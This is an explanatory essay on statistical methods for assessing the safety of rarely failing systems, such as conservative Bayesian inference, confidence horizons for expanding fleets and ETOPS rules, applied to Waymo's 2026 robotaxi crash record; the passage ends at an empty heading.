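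Any error in the ratio carries over to the conclusion. If one in 20 of the fleet's crashes were severe instead of one in 100, the fleet could just meet the minor-crash limit and still have five times the tolerated rate of severe crashes. Checking the ratio directly would require the same long driving that counting minor crashes was meant to avoid. By the rule of three, it takes 300 minor crashes without a severe one to show that no more than one in 100 is severe, which means 300 million miles at one minor crash per million miles. Counting minor crashes therefore saves time only if there is some other reason to trust the ratio.

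Predicting an automated system's serious crashes from the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes is unreliable. In data published by Waymo through June 2026, human drivers on comparable roads had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death, or one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about one for every 60. At the human ratio, Waymo's injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. For a system that handled everyday traffic well but unusual situations badly, the human ratio would predict too few serious crashes.

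Part of the difference comes from how people count crashes. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police, but does not adjust the figure for serious crashes. Without the adjustment, the human ratio would be about one in 12. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 78% of the highly automated vehicle crashes they studied were too minor for a reasonable person to report. They also found that nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the more serious crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt.

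Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared US crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes during a turn across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless total. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars ran into the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers did so about as often as they were hit. A crash count dominated by other people's mistakes is weak evidence of how often the driverless car would make a dangerous mistake.

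Estimating a separate ratio for each fleet requires enough severe crashes. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported a comparison between Waymo and New York's for-hire cars. The researchers have since retracted it, citing discrepancies in the city's data. The comparison gave Waymo 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but 1.5 times the rate of crashes with death or serious injury. The second figure relied on three Waymo crashes. In one of them, according to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, a Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. Leaving out that crash would have reduced the 1.5 to 1.0. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but says that a sufficient sample will take more miles.

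Another problem with near misses is that their link to crashes varies from place to place. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the estimated relationship was about ten times as strong in Virginia. The study also compares roads, not drivers, and a driverless car that brakes hard at the first sign of trouble might have more hard stops than a human driver but fewer crashes.

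Li and colleagues cite two tests for using near misses in place of crashes: both kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The first is harder to check because it requires investigating individual crashes. Physical measurements can help. Waymo estimates how much each collision changed a vehicle's speed, one of the best predictors of injury, and finds that the change was below one mile per hour in 41% of its reported collisions. Engineers could give those collisions little weight and concentrate on the ones with larger changes in speed.

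Lesser events are also useful as warnings, even when nobody knows their ratio to deaths. If hard braking doubled after a software update, engineers could look for the cause within days.

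## Combining field experience with what was known before launch

The rule of three treats a system as if nobody knew anything about it before its first use. In practice, engineers have tested it, reviewed its design and compared it with earlier systems. Counting that knowledge can greatly reduce the field experience needed, but the conclusion then depends on whether the engineers were right.

### Doubt about the safety claim

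Suppose engineers claim that a new system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident each time someone uses it, and they are 99% confident in the claim. If they are wrong, they are sure that the chance is no higher than one in a thousand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an upper bound on the chance of an accident at the next use:

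pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

The claimed probability is qL, the confidence in the claim is pL, and qH is the worst probability the engineers consider possible if the claim is false. In the example, pL × qL is about one in a billion, and (1 − pL) × qH is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. Their sum, the bound, is about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false.

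Claiming a lower accident rate hardly reduces the bound. If the engineers claimed one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence, the bound would still be about one in 100,000. Raising their confidence to 99.9% would reduce it to one in a million, and so would adding a backup system that limited the worst case to one in 10,000. A developer may therefore gain more from paying outsiders to look for mistakes in its safety argument than from trying to prove an even lower accident rate.

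Such mistakes do happen. Bishop and his coauthors cite the Fukushima nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had certified before two crashes killed 346 people.

The same reasoning applies to any estimate of a very small risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. As a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed, they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but only by at most one in a billion. A second, independent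 argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to be wrong.

British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement was at most one failure in every 10,000 times the software was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review found that the plant would still be safe enough overall, partly because it had a simpler hardware backup. At one stage, some of those involved seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident the software met the original requirement, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

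*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, calculates how much confidence that step requires. If the software might fail every time when the claim is false, the experts would need to be 99.91% confident in a failure rate of one in 10,000. Later tests of the software did support a rate of one in 1,000 with high confidence.

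### How safe use reduces the doubt

Safe use makes the worst possibilities less believable. A system that failed one time in ten would probably have failed within a few dozen uses, so an assessor who has seen a thousand safe ones can no longer take that rate seriously. After n uses without an accident, the bound becomes:

[pL × qL(1 − qL)^n + (1 − pL) × z(1 − z)^n] / [pL(1 − qL)^n + (1 − pL)(1 − z)^n]

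The worst case is now z, and the assessor chooses the value of z that makes the whole expression largest. A high z would almost certainly have caused an accident already, and a low z adds little risk, so the most pessimistic choice lies between them. At first, it is roughly one in n.

Bishop and colleagues give an example in which engineers are 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000. If there is no limit on how bad the system might be when they are wrong, the formula gives these results:

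| Accident-free uses | Highest chance of an accident at the next use |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

It takes about 940 accident-free uses to bring the bound on the accident rate down to one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed rate. A short-haul airliner could make that many flights in a year, but a reactor's protection system may never be needed that often. Claiming a rate of one in a billion with the same 80% confidence would reduce the number of uses needed only to about 850, while raising confidence in the original claim to 98% would reduce it to about 80.

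These figures are predictions for the next use, averaged over the assessor's uncertainty. They differ from upper confidence bounds, which for 1,000 clean uses would be about one in 333. A related calculation gives the confidence horizon, the amount of future use that a clean record can support.

The bound never falls below the original claim, however long the record, because the assessor has not said how likely lower rates are. This changes if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, which might be reasonable for very simple software with a mathematical proof of correctness. A long enough record without failures can then support any rate, however low.

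### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so they often choose a prior with a mathematically convenient shape. This does little harm when there are many failures to count, but with few or none, the shape can determine the result. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free uses to give 99% confidence that the next 46 will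 also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior gives to three broad ranges and assume the worst about everything else. In one version, the requirement rises to 46,861. The difference comes entirely from details of the prior that an assessor may have had no reason to believe.

Conservative Bayesian inference leaves those details out. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to the question of whether a driverless car has a fatality rate no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

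1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. In their example, this is 90% confidence, before road testing, that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate.
2. The assessor considers every prior that fits this statement.
3. Bayes' rule updates each of them using the miles driven and the deaths observed.
4. The assessor reports the lowest resulting confidence that the car meets the target.

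Zhao and his coauthors proved which prior is worst, so nobody has to try them all. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts 90% probability on a fatality rate of exactly a hundredth of the human rate and 10% on a rate just above the human one, because an unsafe car that barely misses the target is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

A car with the human fatality rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the much safer car would have a 99% chance. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the unsafe car and 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the safe one. The safe car's share of the total is 95%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is the safe one. This takes about a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior.

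A single death removes this advantage. By the same formula, the car would then need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in a conventional test that allows for one death. The requirement rises because the worst case has changed. The assessor now assumes that a safe car would have the lowest fatality rate physically possible, which Zhao and his coauthors put at one per quadrillion miles. A death would be extremely unlikely in such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that this car is unsafe.

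### Can developers choose the prior they want?

The obvious objection is that prior confidence is a judgment, and a developer who wants to launch has every reason to judge generously. Keeping the rest of the driverless-car example the same shows how much is at stake:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
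| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Defenders of the method reply that it uses only the limited beliefs an assessor can defend, and reports the worst conclusion consistent with them. A developer can't gain by choosing a favorable shape for the prior, and a skeptical regulator knows which number to challenge. This is an improvement, but the result still depends heavily on that number. A developer who persuaded the assessor to raise it from 80% to 90% would halve the required driving.

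The 69-million-mile test is also weak by itself. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass it 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the 275-million-mile test. Most of the final 95% confidence already existed before the car had driven at all.

The best source for the prior is the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of systems that had passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and then allowing for the weaknesses of that data. They see the most promise in cars with a simple backup, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify the backup without understanding the machine-learning software that drives the car. But driverless cars have a short history, and they acknowledge that justifying such strong prior beliefs needs more research.

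The claim doesn't have to be that ambitious. With 90% confidence that the car is only seven times safer than human drivers, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to just 80 million. An assessor could defend that claim far more easily.

Drug regulators have dealt with the same objection. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the agency expects companies to justify their priors, state explicitly what counts as success and work out in advance how the trial design would perform, often by simulation. A similar rule for driverless cars would reveal the 47% figure before testing began. The regulator could then accept the prior but still ask for more miles.

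### When a cautious method gives optimistic results

An estimate is conservative only for a particular question, set of beliefs and model of how failures occur. For example, the prior that gives the lowest confidence that the system meets a target failure rate is different from the one that gives the highest average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one of these questions to answer the other makes the system look safer than a correct analysis would.

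A model that is too simple can have the same effect. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) criticizes methods that give a car a single accident rate for all kinds of driving. He compared conservative Bayesian inference using a single rate with a model that tracked the car's operating modes, and the conservative method sometimes gave the more optimistic result.

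Missing details in the failure log can cause an even larger error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad, considers software that monitors a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Before seeing any field data, the assessor is 90% confident that the combined rate of the two kinds of failure is at most about one in nine billion decisions.

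Whether the log records the kind of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that its total failure rate is below a particular limit, and then fails once. If the log doesn't record how it failed, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. If the log does record it, the assessor needs about 10 trillion. A fleet making a billion such decisions a day would take about ten days in the first case and 27 years in the second.

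This is because a more detailed log lets a pessimist fit assumptions to the type of failure recorded. If the failure was a missed hazard, the pessimist can assume that a good monitor's rare failures would nearly all be false alarms, so this monitor is probably a bad one. If it was a false alarm, the pessimist can assume that they would nearly all be missed hazards and reach the same conclusion. Neither argument is available when the log records only "a failure". The 10-trillion figure also assumes that even a good monitor has some small minimum rate of each kind of failure. Without that assumption, a single failure of known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of correct operation restores it.

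An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of each failure can still be cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. For two such failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. Recording the type from the start is better but takes work. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, engineers have to determine whether the car would have been in danger had it not braked, so they need to keep the sensor data from before the braking.

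The same paper finds that even a record with no failures can mislead if failures are not independent. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, a long run of correct decisions first raises the worst-case confidence and then lowers it, eventually toward zero. An unreliable monitor could have produced the same run if the car had stayed in easy conditions.

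## How fast to expand use as experience builds

Companies usually introduce a risky new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Intuition is a poor guide to how fast to expand. If a hundred cars have driven for six months without a serious crash, that might justify another six months, or ten times as many cars, or neither. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to use a clean record to calculate how likely a system is to complete a given amount of future use without a mishap. A mishap can be a death, a crash or any other event the decision-maker wants to avoid.

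### The confidence horizon

Some systems may have no dangerous faults at all. Suppose engineers put the probability of this at P before launch. If they are wrong, suppose that a fault causes a mishap on each use with probability q. The chance of n uses without a mishap is then:

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't depend on n, because a design without dangerous faults never causes a mishap, however long people use it. The calculation leaves out mishaps with other causes, such as worn brakes or another driver's recklessness. Engineers who are 82% confident that a design has no dangerous faults should therefore put the chance that it will never cause a mishap at 82% or higher.

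Mishap-free use increases this chance, because a faulty system might already have failed. After T uses without a mishap, the chance of another kT without one is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and his coauthors use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the value that gives the lowest answer. Suppose P is 82% and the system has made 1,000 trips without a mishap. The worst case is then a fault that causes a mishap about once in 1,400 trips. A system with that fault would have a 49% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without a mishap and a 24% chance of completing all 2,000. The formula gives (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.24) / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.49), or a 95% chance that the next 1,000 trips will also be free of mishaps.

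At 95% confidence, 1,000 safe trips therefore support 1,000 more. That is the system's confidence horizon, the amount of future use over which the chance of no mishap stays at or above the required level. The horizon is always k times the past mishap-free use, and k depends only on the prior confidence and the required level:

| k | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for a 99% chance |
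| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

These horizons are much longer than those from the rule of three. After 6,000 safe trips, the rule gives an upper confidence bound of one mishap in 2,000 trips. If that were the true rate, the chance of a mishap would reach 5% after about 100 more trips. Engineers with 82% prior confidence can instead support another 6,000 trips.

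The difference comes entirely from the prior confidence. Raising it from 50% to 92% makes the horizon 25 times as long. In the last row of the table, the prior confidence is almost as high as the required confidence, so the record adds very little. The record contributes most when the regulator asks for a modest extension.

The required confidence level also applies to each horizon separately. A regulator who repeatedly extends permission at 95% confidence accepts up to a 5% chance of a mishap each time. With 82% prior confidence, the system's lifetime chance of a mishap could be up to 18%.

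### Constant and growing fleets

With a fixed number of vehicles, the horizon can be expressed in calendar time. If k is 5, one safe year supports five more years of operation. In a one-year pilot, two safe months would provide enough evidence for the remaining ten. For a fleet with a working life of 30 years, five safe years would support the other 25.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and each starts work at once. Total use then grows with the square of time, because both the number of vehicles and their time on the road increase. With k at 5, the record supports five times as much use again, for a total of six times the use so far. The fleet reaches that total when it has been running √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has now, so one safe year supports only about 1.45 more years. In general, the calendar horizon is √(k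 + 1) − 1 times the time since production began. With k at 1, one safe year supports only about five more months.

The production rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a factory making 1,000 cars a month has the same calendar horizon as one making ten. Changing the rate does affect the horizon, though. After five years of steady production with k at 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then doubles production, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production instead, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and doesn't recover until year eight.

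The horizon can fall much further at the end of a pilot. In another of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for 24 months. With k at 5, the horizon is ten years if the company continues the same pilot, but it falls to about ten months if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon at or above 15.4 months.

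The horizon, which is the period of future operation that a company's safety record can support, gives the regulator time to react. If collecting and checking the safety data takes a year, the company shouldn't expand so quickly that its record supports only ten more months of operation. The regulator should calculate the horizon using the planned expansion, since using the current fleet size would make it look too long.

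### Where the calculation breaks down

The method suits simple systems best, because engineers can rarely claim that a complicated one has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think the claim could be plausible for a factory or mining vehicle with a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when the vehicle approaches an obstacle too quickly. They don't think it is plausible for a car in ordinary traffic.

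For such cars they suggest an approximation that works only for early tests. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and the regulator wants a 90% chance of no accident during testing. At that accident rate, a million kilometers would carry only a 1% risk, so for a short test the car is almost as good as one without faults. This gives a k of 3. If each car drives 10,000 kilometers a month, the developer could test one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months would justify 39 more, or another 4.3 months with nine cars. To continue much further, the developer would need new evidence of a lower accident rate, for example from more extensive simulation.

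One mishap destroys all the confidence, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault, and the method then assumes the worst about how often that fault will cause a mishap. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident per 100 million kilometers, an accident in the first 100,000 would be a strong warning.

It becomes unreasonable later, because even a car that meets its target will eventually have an accident. A car that just meets it has about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometers and about a 50% chance within 70 million. After billions of kilometers, a regulator can just count accidents. In 2022, Bishop and his coauthors had no good method for the period in between, when a few mishaps have occurred but too few to give a reliable rate. This is a problem for robotaxis because companies may want to expand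 most during that period.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its operating conditions change. A single test car, for example, can't cover every region where a future fleet will drive. Companies that frequently update their software can rely on the old record only if they can show that the updates didn't make the car less safe.

Finally, the method covers only whether a mishap happens at all. An insurer who has to pay for every crash would also want to know how many to expect.

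### Why a thousand test flights can be enough

A new airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before regulators certify it, but a successful type's whole fleet may make 100 million to a billion flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the same survival formula to explain why certification works anyway.

One argument is that checking the design of aircraft software mainly provides confidence that it has no dangerous faults. The industry standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and inspectors don't expect to find faults at that stage. The test flights then have to provide enough evidence for only the first six months or so of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

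In the table above, with 92% prior confidence, 1,000 safe test flights support 5,000 more at 95% confidence. Nine aircraft making three flights a day would complete those 5,000 in about six months. The 6,000 flights completed by then would support another 30,000. After seven such steps, the total could reach 280 million flights, although no manufacturer could build aircraft that fast. The record could therefore support any realistic growth in the fleet, as long as the 92% was justified and nothing went wrong.

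This theory tries to explain why certification works, but regulators don't follow it as a procedure. Western aviation authorities ask for evidence that software developers followed good practice, not for a probability that the software has no design faults. Rushby and colleagues proposed testing the theory by asking certifiers what probabilities they would assign and whether they found the reasoning plausible. The theory also assumes that a failure stops the expansion. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, US regulators allowed the aircraft to keep flying, and a second crashed less than five months later.

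### Twin-engine flights far from airports

Aviation has a more explicit example of use expanding with experience. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. US rules have therefore long limited how far such aircraft may fly from an airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine. The limit was 60 minutes from 1953, with exceptions of up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean from 1977. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under a program called ETOPS. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) extended the program beyond 180 minutes and removed the time limit in certain parts of the world.

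The aircraft has to qualify, and so does the airline. Under the standard route in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. That is about a year of flying for 34 twin-engine aircraft at ten hours a day. Their rate of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over 12 months, must then be low enough for the distance requested. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) sets out the experience an airline normally needs:

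| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes planned to reach 0.02 | 12 months |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute flights |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | Existing 180-minute approval |

The performance bar becomes stricter as flights go farther, which keeps the risk from growing with distance. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine aircraft loses an engine about once every 10,000 flight-hours. If it then flies for two hours on the other engine, the chance of losing that one too is about one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure per 100 million flight-hours, which matches the target in the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985). At 0.02 shutdowns and three hours on one engine, the same calculation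 gives about one per 400 million flight-hours.

By the rule of three, confirming the 1985 target directly would take 300 million flight-hours without a double failure. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, since 250,000 engine-hours would produce 12 or 13 of them at the shutdown rate limit for 120-minute operations. As long as the engines fail independently, the rate of double failures can be calculated from the rate of single ones.

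To justify longer flights, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) measured risk by multiplying the length of the route, the average distance to an airport and the square of the engine shutdown rate. Halving the shutdown rate therefore allows four times the average distance at the same risk, for a route of the same length.

The FAA compares the observed shutdown rate with the limit without adding a margin for chance. A fleet that accumulated the minimum 250,000 engine-hours within the 12 months that the FAA averages would have about a 24% chance of meeting the 0.02 limit even if its true rate were 0.03. The year of shorter flights provides some protection because it gives the FAA time to collect more data before the aircraft fly farther.

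Worldwide, twin-engine aircraft made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Boeing (2015), in an article written when the 2007 rule was new, counted more than 5.5 million since 1985. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the rate the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance to keep fleets under the limits. Engines might have improved anyway, but the rules gave manufacturers a strong reason to find the cause of every shutdown.

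An airline's engine shutdown rate can be misleading if its fleet is small. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. With ten aircraft, a single shutdown would push the rate to 0.014 and keep it above the limit for a year. Even if the small airline's engines were twice as reliable as the limit requires, it would have at least one shutdown in about three years out of ten. The FAA therefore investigates when an airline's rate is high, but doesn't withdraw approval for that alone. If it finds a systemic problem in the airline's maintenance or operations, it can shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval.

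The FAA later made the experience requirements more flexible. With the Boeing 777, it began approving new aircraft for long flights without any service record. In exchange, manufacturers had to show they had corrected the relevant faults of their earlier aircraft and pass demanding ground and flight tests. Most airlines approved since then have also used an accelerated process instead of waiting the full 12 months at each step. The industry had decades of experience with similar aircraft and knew what tended to go wrong, so a new model no longer had to build a track record from zero.

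The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA described failures with a shared cause as a bigger threat than two unrelated failures. A Lockheed L-1011 nearly lost all its engines after mechanics made the same installation error on each one. One of the FAA's remedies is to keep a single mechanic from working on both engines. Driverless cars that run the same software can also fail from a shared cause, but they have no remedy this easy.

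One failure can also cause the next. When one of two engines fails, pilots normally increase the thrust on the other. Rolls-Royce found that under some conditions, prolonged high thrust made certain compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engines vibrate so much that they could break. Flying to an airport on the remaining engine could therefore make that engine fail too.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) restricted Boeing 787s with the affected engines. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that their ETOPS limit fell from 330 minutes to 140. The agency acted on single-engine failures and cracked blades, without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines. It skipped the usual public comment period and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals.

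## What the robotaxi record shows and does not show

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough to apply these methods to real crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver behind the wheel) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the human benchmark of 0.21.

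### How many serious crashes there were

The rate of 0.01 is so heavily rounded that the number of crashes is more informative. Waymo says that human drivers would have had 55 additional serious crashes over the same distance, and that its own rate is 94.8% lower. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones.

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise estimate of the rate. A fleet that averaged 8.8 over this distance would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and one that averaged 0.6 would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. The 95% interval is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 85% to 99% fewer than human drivers. The interval for injury crashes is much narrower, at 79% to 85% fewer, because there were many more of them (about 183, against 1,024 expected).

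The evidence on serious crashes varies between cities:

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | under 0.01% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

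More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the human benchmark is about four times as high as in Phoenix. The result holds without San Francisco, because Waymo had one serious crash elsewhere, against about 25 expected.

The count of three may rise as more police reports arrive, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has a police report of a death or an incapacitating injury. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in a crash with a Waymo in nearby Tempe. Phoenix's count of one must therefore leave out at least one of these two crashes.

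More crashes have occurred since June. In July, a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles and then crossed into a Waymo's lane, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In September, a speeding SUV in Los Angeles drove into a Waymo on the wrong side of the road, according to Waymo's report in The Machine Record. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo, and two of its passengers reported serious injuries, according to The Machine Record. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a November crash that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries.

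Adding all of these would raise the count to about ten, because Waymo counts crashed vehicles and the November crash involved two of its cars. Ten would still be 83% below the 58 expected from human drivers, even without counting the extra miles driven since June.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but NHTSA estimates that human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. To adjust for this, Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

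A second adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Robotaxi passengers travel mostly in dense neighborhoods, where human drivers also crash more often. In data through July 2024, Waymo (2025) found that matching the benchmark to those neighborhoods raised the human injury rate by 29%. If that percentage still holds, removing the adjustments has the following effect:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes expected | Waymo's reduction |
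| --- | --- | --- |
| Both adjustments | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| No adjustment for location | 794 | 77% |
| Neither | 540 | 66% |

Without either adjustment, Waymo still had about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers. The serious-crash benchmark has no similar correction, so it probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

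The benchmark also excludes freeways, where human drivers crash less often per mile. Waymo describes its freeway driving as limited but doesn't make clear whether the 271.3 million miles include it. Even if a tenth of those miles were on freeways and human drivers never had serious crashes on them, the expected number of serious crashes would fall only from 58 to 52. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day either, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

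Waymo's crash rate counts crashed vehicles per mile, so the human rate it is compared with should too. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers' by about 70%.

Waymo's empty cars have no occupants to injure, which gives it an advantage unrelated to driving skill. Jang found that human crashes were much more likely than driverless ones to involve an injury, but that about 42% of the gap disappeared when he counted only driverless cars with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% below the human benchmark. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction.

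The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says the comparison is meant to measure its effect on the roads as they are. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly accounts for the effect of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record therefore can't directly show whether Waymo meets Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

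Waymo also pools the results of every software version since 2020. It argues that recent miles dominate the total, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyze. This is partly true. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so a new version could cover 20 million miles in about five weeks. Over that distance, a version only as safe as human drivers would average about four serious crashes and would almost certainly have at least one. But a version three times as dangerous as Waymo's average would have about a 50% chance of having none.

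### An independent check

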